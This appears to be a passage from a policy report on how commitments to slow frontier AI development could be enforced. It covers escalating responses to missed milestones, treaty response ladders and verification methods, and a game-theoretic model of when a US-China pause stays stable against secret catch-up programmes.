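The experiment suggests another risk of mild early stages. If developers respond to each other as the players appeared to, one unpunished miss could lead to several more before the schedule reaches a severe penalty. Responding promptly to the first miss may therefore matter even if the penalty is small, as it did in the communities that Ostrom studied.

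A regulator shouldn't assume that only lagging developers need watching, because the findings differ on whether they have the strongest reason to miss a milestone. The experiment's main result and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the follower always races, suggest that they may. In Gan's model, however, a lab with only a 15 percent chance of winning gains about a fifth less from each month of speed, relative to what it has at stake, than a lab tied with two rivals.

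How strictly to treat a lagging developer depends on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable system creates danger, so a follower can safely catch up while the leader waits at the safety threshold. A schedule based on that model could exempt a lagging developer from losing compute until it approached the leader's capability. In Gan's model, each lab's research adds to the danger, so the same exemption would be a mistake. The exemption would make more sense for milestones concerned with the effects of the most capable public model than for those meant to prevent theft or loss of control inside each company.

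## Whether commitments hold between countries

A regulator that finds a missed milestone can fine a developer or take away some of its compute, but no court or regulator has that power over the United States or China. If one country secretly breaks a promise to slow down, the other can protest, impose sanctions or even use force, but the simplest response is to resume its own development. Doing so restarts the race both sides had agreed to stop, as a grim trigger between developers would.

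All the staged designs for countries are still proposals. The most detailed evidence on whether one would hold is a formal model by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock*. It applies the takeoff scenario to a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, but by then the follower has caught up. If both pause for 12 months, the chance falls to 27 percent. A mutual pause can also last longer, which lowers the chance to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36.

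These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes the takeoff period. If the other country instead continues until it also completes the period, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 percent with a 24-month mutual pause, compared with 99 percent in a race.

Domestic rules can backfire when a foreign rival is racing. The risk ceiling that modestly reduced the danger in Gan's one-country scenario raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent with a racing rival. It slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

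### Response ladders in three designs

The most detailed ladder is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

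A suspected breach would lead to the following steps:

- The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
- If that doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, can approve a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
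- If the council finds a violation, it can require stricter monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
- As a last resort, a member may take "Protective Actions" to stop the development of superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The other members agree not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

Five days is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long. But the dispute procedure has no deadline for the council's decision and doesn't specify how much hardware a violator must surrender.

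The voting rules are a larger weakness. The council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. But a single country can begin a Protective Action if it has credible evidence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The treaty's most dangerous step would therefore be easier to start than an inspection that might show it was unnecessary. An automatic right to a limited number of inspections would reduce this problem. The draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, which should limit harassment.

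A country could also leave, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before it had to make up its emissions shortfall. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over its larger chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Other parties could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

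*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), covers six ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If these produce suspicious but inconclusive evidence of a breach, the inspecting side can escalate in steps. It can first ask for clarification, then examine the suspect site or organisation more intensively, and later ask to see normally confidential information, such as code.

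In an extreme case, the inspecting side could demand that the other country switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. This would be expensive and would not affect hidden clusters, but it would stop any violation on the declared ones while inspectors worked. The paper's remaining option is to impose a partial penalty, or a full one with some probability, which should discourage a country from combining many small, ambiguous breaches into a serious violation.

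A third proposal has a much simpler response. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Public AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during its development. If they decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty countries would have to ensure that its development paused.

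| Design | What starts the response | Stages | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A suspected breach by a country | Explanation; challenge inspection; stricter monitoring, surrender of hardware or sanctions; force as a last resort | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain, 24 hours to open a site; none for the council's decision |
| Baker and colleagues | Ambiguous evidence about compliance | Clarification; focused investigation; more intrusive checks; temporary shutdown of clusters; partial penalties | None given |
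| Scholefield and colleagues | A model that poses an unacceptable risk | A pause in the model's development | Tests at intervals that the institutes approve |

The conditional treaty resembles an if-then commitment between countries, and it depends heavily on who runs the tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. The United States would then rely on a Chinese body to find that a Chinese model was too dangerous to continue developing, and China would likewise rely on an American body to judge American models.

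### What a country could hide

Inspectors can respond only to what they find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals paid more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. They judge hidden sites to be the hardest part of the problem, and the first to become unmanageable as dangerous models come to need less compute.

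A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a data centre with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. If a government actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out one equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to hide. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

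Even a site at the lower end of that range could break the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations before the government had to acknowledge a complaint. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second, so 10,000 of them running at half that speed would reach the limit in about 28 hours. One such run would not give the country a decisive lead, since several models released in 2025 used four or five times as much compute. The ladder can't prevent a first breach of this kind, but it might prevent the months of further work needed to overtake a rival.

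### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan examines how long a secret programme would take to catch up. In the scenario, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but both keep adding chips. If the follower starts a secret programme late in the pause, it has more compute than it would have had at the beginning, so it takes less time to reach the leader's frozen level.

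At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. With compute doubling every six months, the time it needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and to 5.7 months after two years.

Gan then asks when each government would rather keep the agreement than cheat. In the main example, each country values survival at 1 and control over AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. These inputs give four outcomes for a country:

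| Outcome | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Cheating is tempting because 3.2 is more than 2.5. The threat to restart is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. But it works only if the discovery comes in time. If m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme and w is the number of months available to respond, deterrence requires:

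m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

With 12 months available, the monthly discovery rate, m, must be at least 0.032. Faster discovery lowers each country's payoff more, and Gan sets the reduction at 27 times m. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which the agreement would leave both countries worse off than racing.

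In this example, monitoring at the lowest rate that deters the follower at the start would catch a secret advance in time in only 32 percent of cases. That is enough because the follower weighs the gamble against the benefits of continued cooperation. A government that wanted no more than a 10 percent chance of a successful secret advance would need about six times as much monitoring, which is about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

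### How long the ladder can take

The date of month 18.9 applies if the leader restarts immediately after a discovery. Gan calculates that a one-month delay would bring the date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. At each stage, the longest delay the agreement could survive is the follower's catch-up time minus the required 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Longest delay before restarting |
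|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 5.1 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 3.4 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.7 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | About 6 days |
| 24 | 5.74 months | None |

Suppose a ladder allows five days for an explanation, 25 days for a council decision, a month for an inspection and another month of stricter monitoring (these figures are invented). If the leader restarted only after all these steps, the three-month delay would mean the agreement could not be sustained after about month 7. By month 18, the draft treaty's five-day reply period would take up most of the available time.

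Skipping the early steps would be dangerous too, because a false alarm could restart the race. Gan's model can't show how to balance these risks, since it assumes that every discovery is true. Running the steps in parallel could save time. The accused country could shut down its suspect clusters during the inspection while the other country prepared to restart. The ladder could also get shorter as the pause went on, with a full set of steps in the first months and only an urgent inspection later.

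Gan finds two other ways to extend the agreement. The first is to require the follower to match the leader's safety research as well, which would make a mutual pause safer. Gan illustrates this by lowering the pause's assumed chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 percent, and cooperation can then be supported until month 25.5. The second is to halve the cost of monitoring, which extends cooperation to month 31.8. At that point the pause is due to end before a secret advance could succeed, so the model no longer applies. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the start.

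Some proposed pauses would run far past these dates. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan discusses, would have the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In the model, an agreement that long would need much cheaper monitoring or another way to offset the growth of compute.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan chose the national values and monitoring cost for illustration and does not present any of the dates as an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation could be supported only until month 10.9. The main example assumes that responding to a secret advance by the leader always takes 12 months. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the date until which cooperation can be supported can fall to month 12.4.

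Closely matched countries have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without using the leader's ideas. The two countries could never support an agreement at the basic monitoring cost, but they could start one if that cost were halved. A large lead therefore makes a pause easier to enforce, but the follower may be reluctant to accept an agreement that preserves that lead.

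The example also assumes lower risks than the takeoff scenario itself. In that scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and its threat to race would not be credible. Safety research reduces the danger of racing enough to make the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then be sustained only until month 10.4. Greater danger therefore makes a pause more valuable but, at first, harder to enforce by threatening to race.

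Overtaking a paused rival may not be decisive. In Gan's scenario, even if the follower cheats from the beginning and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still completes the takeoff period first. Cheating succeeds only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps for military or political advantage. Even when both countries could support the agreement, mutual racing is also a possible equilibrium.

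### Hardware that enforces a promise

A country might not have to rely on its rival's restraint if the rival's chips enforced the agreed rule. For example, two countries could use the lockable devices proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* to bind their chips for six months to a rule against large training runs, which would hold even if either government later changed its mind.

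Licences could have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could require every new AI chip to have a lock that disables it unless several governments regularly approve its licence. If a country left the treaty, the others could stop approving its licences. This would disable even new chips in a hidden data centre, as long as their owner couldn't remove the lock. Alternatively, the United States and China could each have a kill switch that permanently shuts down the other's clusters, but governments may be unwilling to give a rival that much power over their economies. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring approval from several parties before a verification device is used for enforcement.

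A fixed lock on a chip could guarantee only that the chip followed rules the lock could recognise. Limiting the speed of connections between chips would be far easier than determining whether a program was safety research or capability research. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections than running finished models, so slow cables could block training while still allowing finished models to run. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken that barrier.

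Locks could also weaken the threat that supports an agreement. Suppose one country trains a model on hidden chips that have no lock. The other needs to restart training in response, but its chips are still locked. In Gan's example, a lock with more than about five months left would delay the response too long even on the first day of the pause. So the rule would need to release the honest country after a confirmed breach, which again raises the question of who confirms it.

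Much of this technology doesn't exist in a form that rival countries could trust. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to check that a finished chip matches its published design and contains no secret way around the controls. Engineers also need to develop tamper-proof enclosures and better ways to tell from the data passing between chips whether the declared job is the one running. Baker and colleagues conclude that countries will probably be able to get around the chip-based checks and the attached devices until this research makes substantial progress.

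Owners of existing chips can avoid a lock more simply, by refusing a software update or by continuing to use older chips that lack the necessary security features. Scher and colleagues therefore expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to data centres. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on people being willing to talk and on inspectors being able to tell when someone is lying.

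### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would hold talks on AI, but they announced no agreement to slow its development. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A few days after the announcement, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

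Neither a channel nor a dialogue sets a limit that a country could break, so a response ladder has nothing yet to enforce. Both resemble early steps on the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. Those steps include secure communication between officials, advance notice of major training runs, and confidential yearly reports on the most powerful systems. The two countries would also test ways to verify how chips are used before the full treaty took effect.

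Requiring both countries to give notice of large training runs could be a useful first milestone, because neither would have to slow down. A missed notice could lead to a request for an explanation within days and then to an inspection. Both governments would learn how quickly they can resolve a dispute before either had to rely on a quick resolution.
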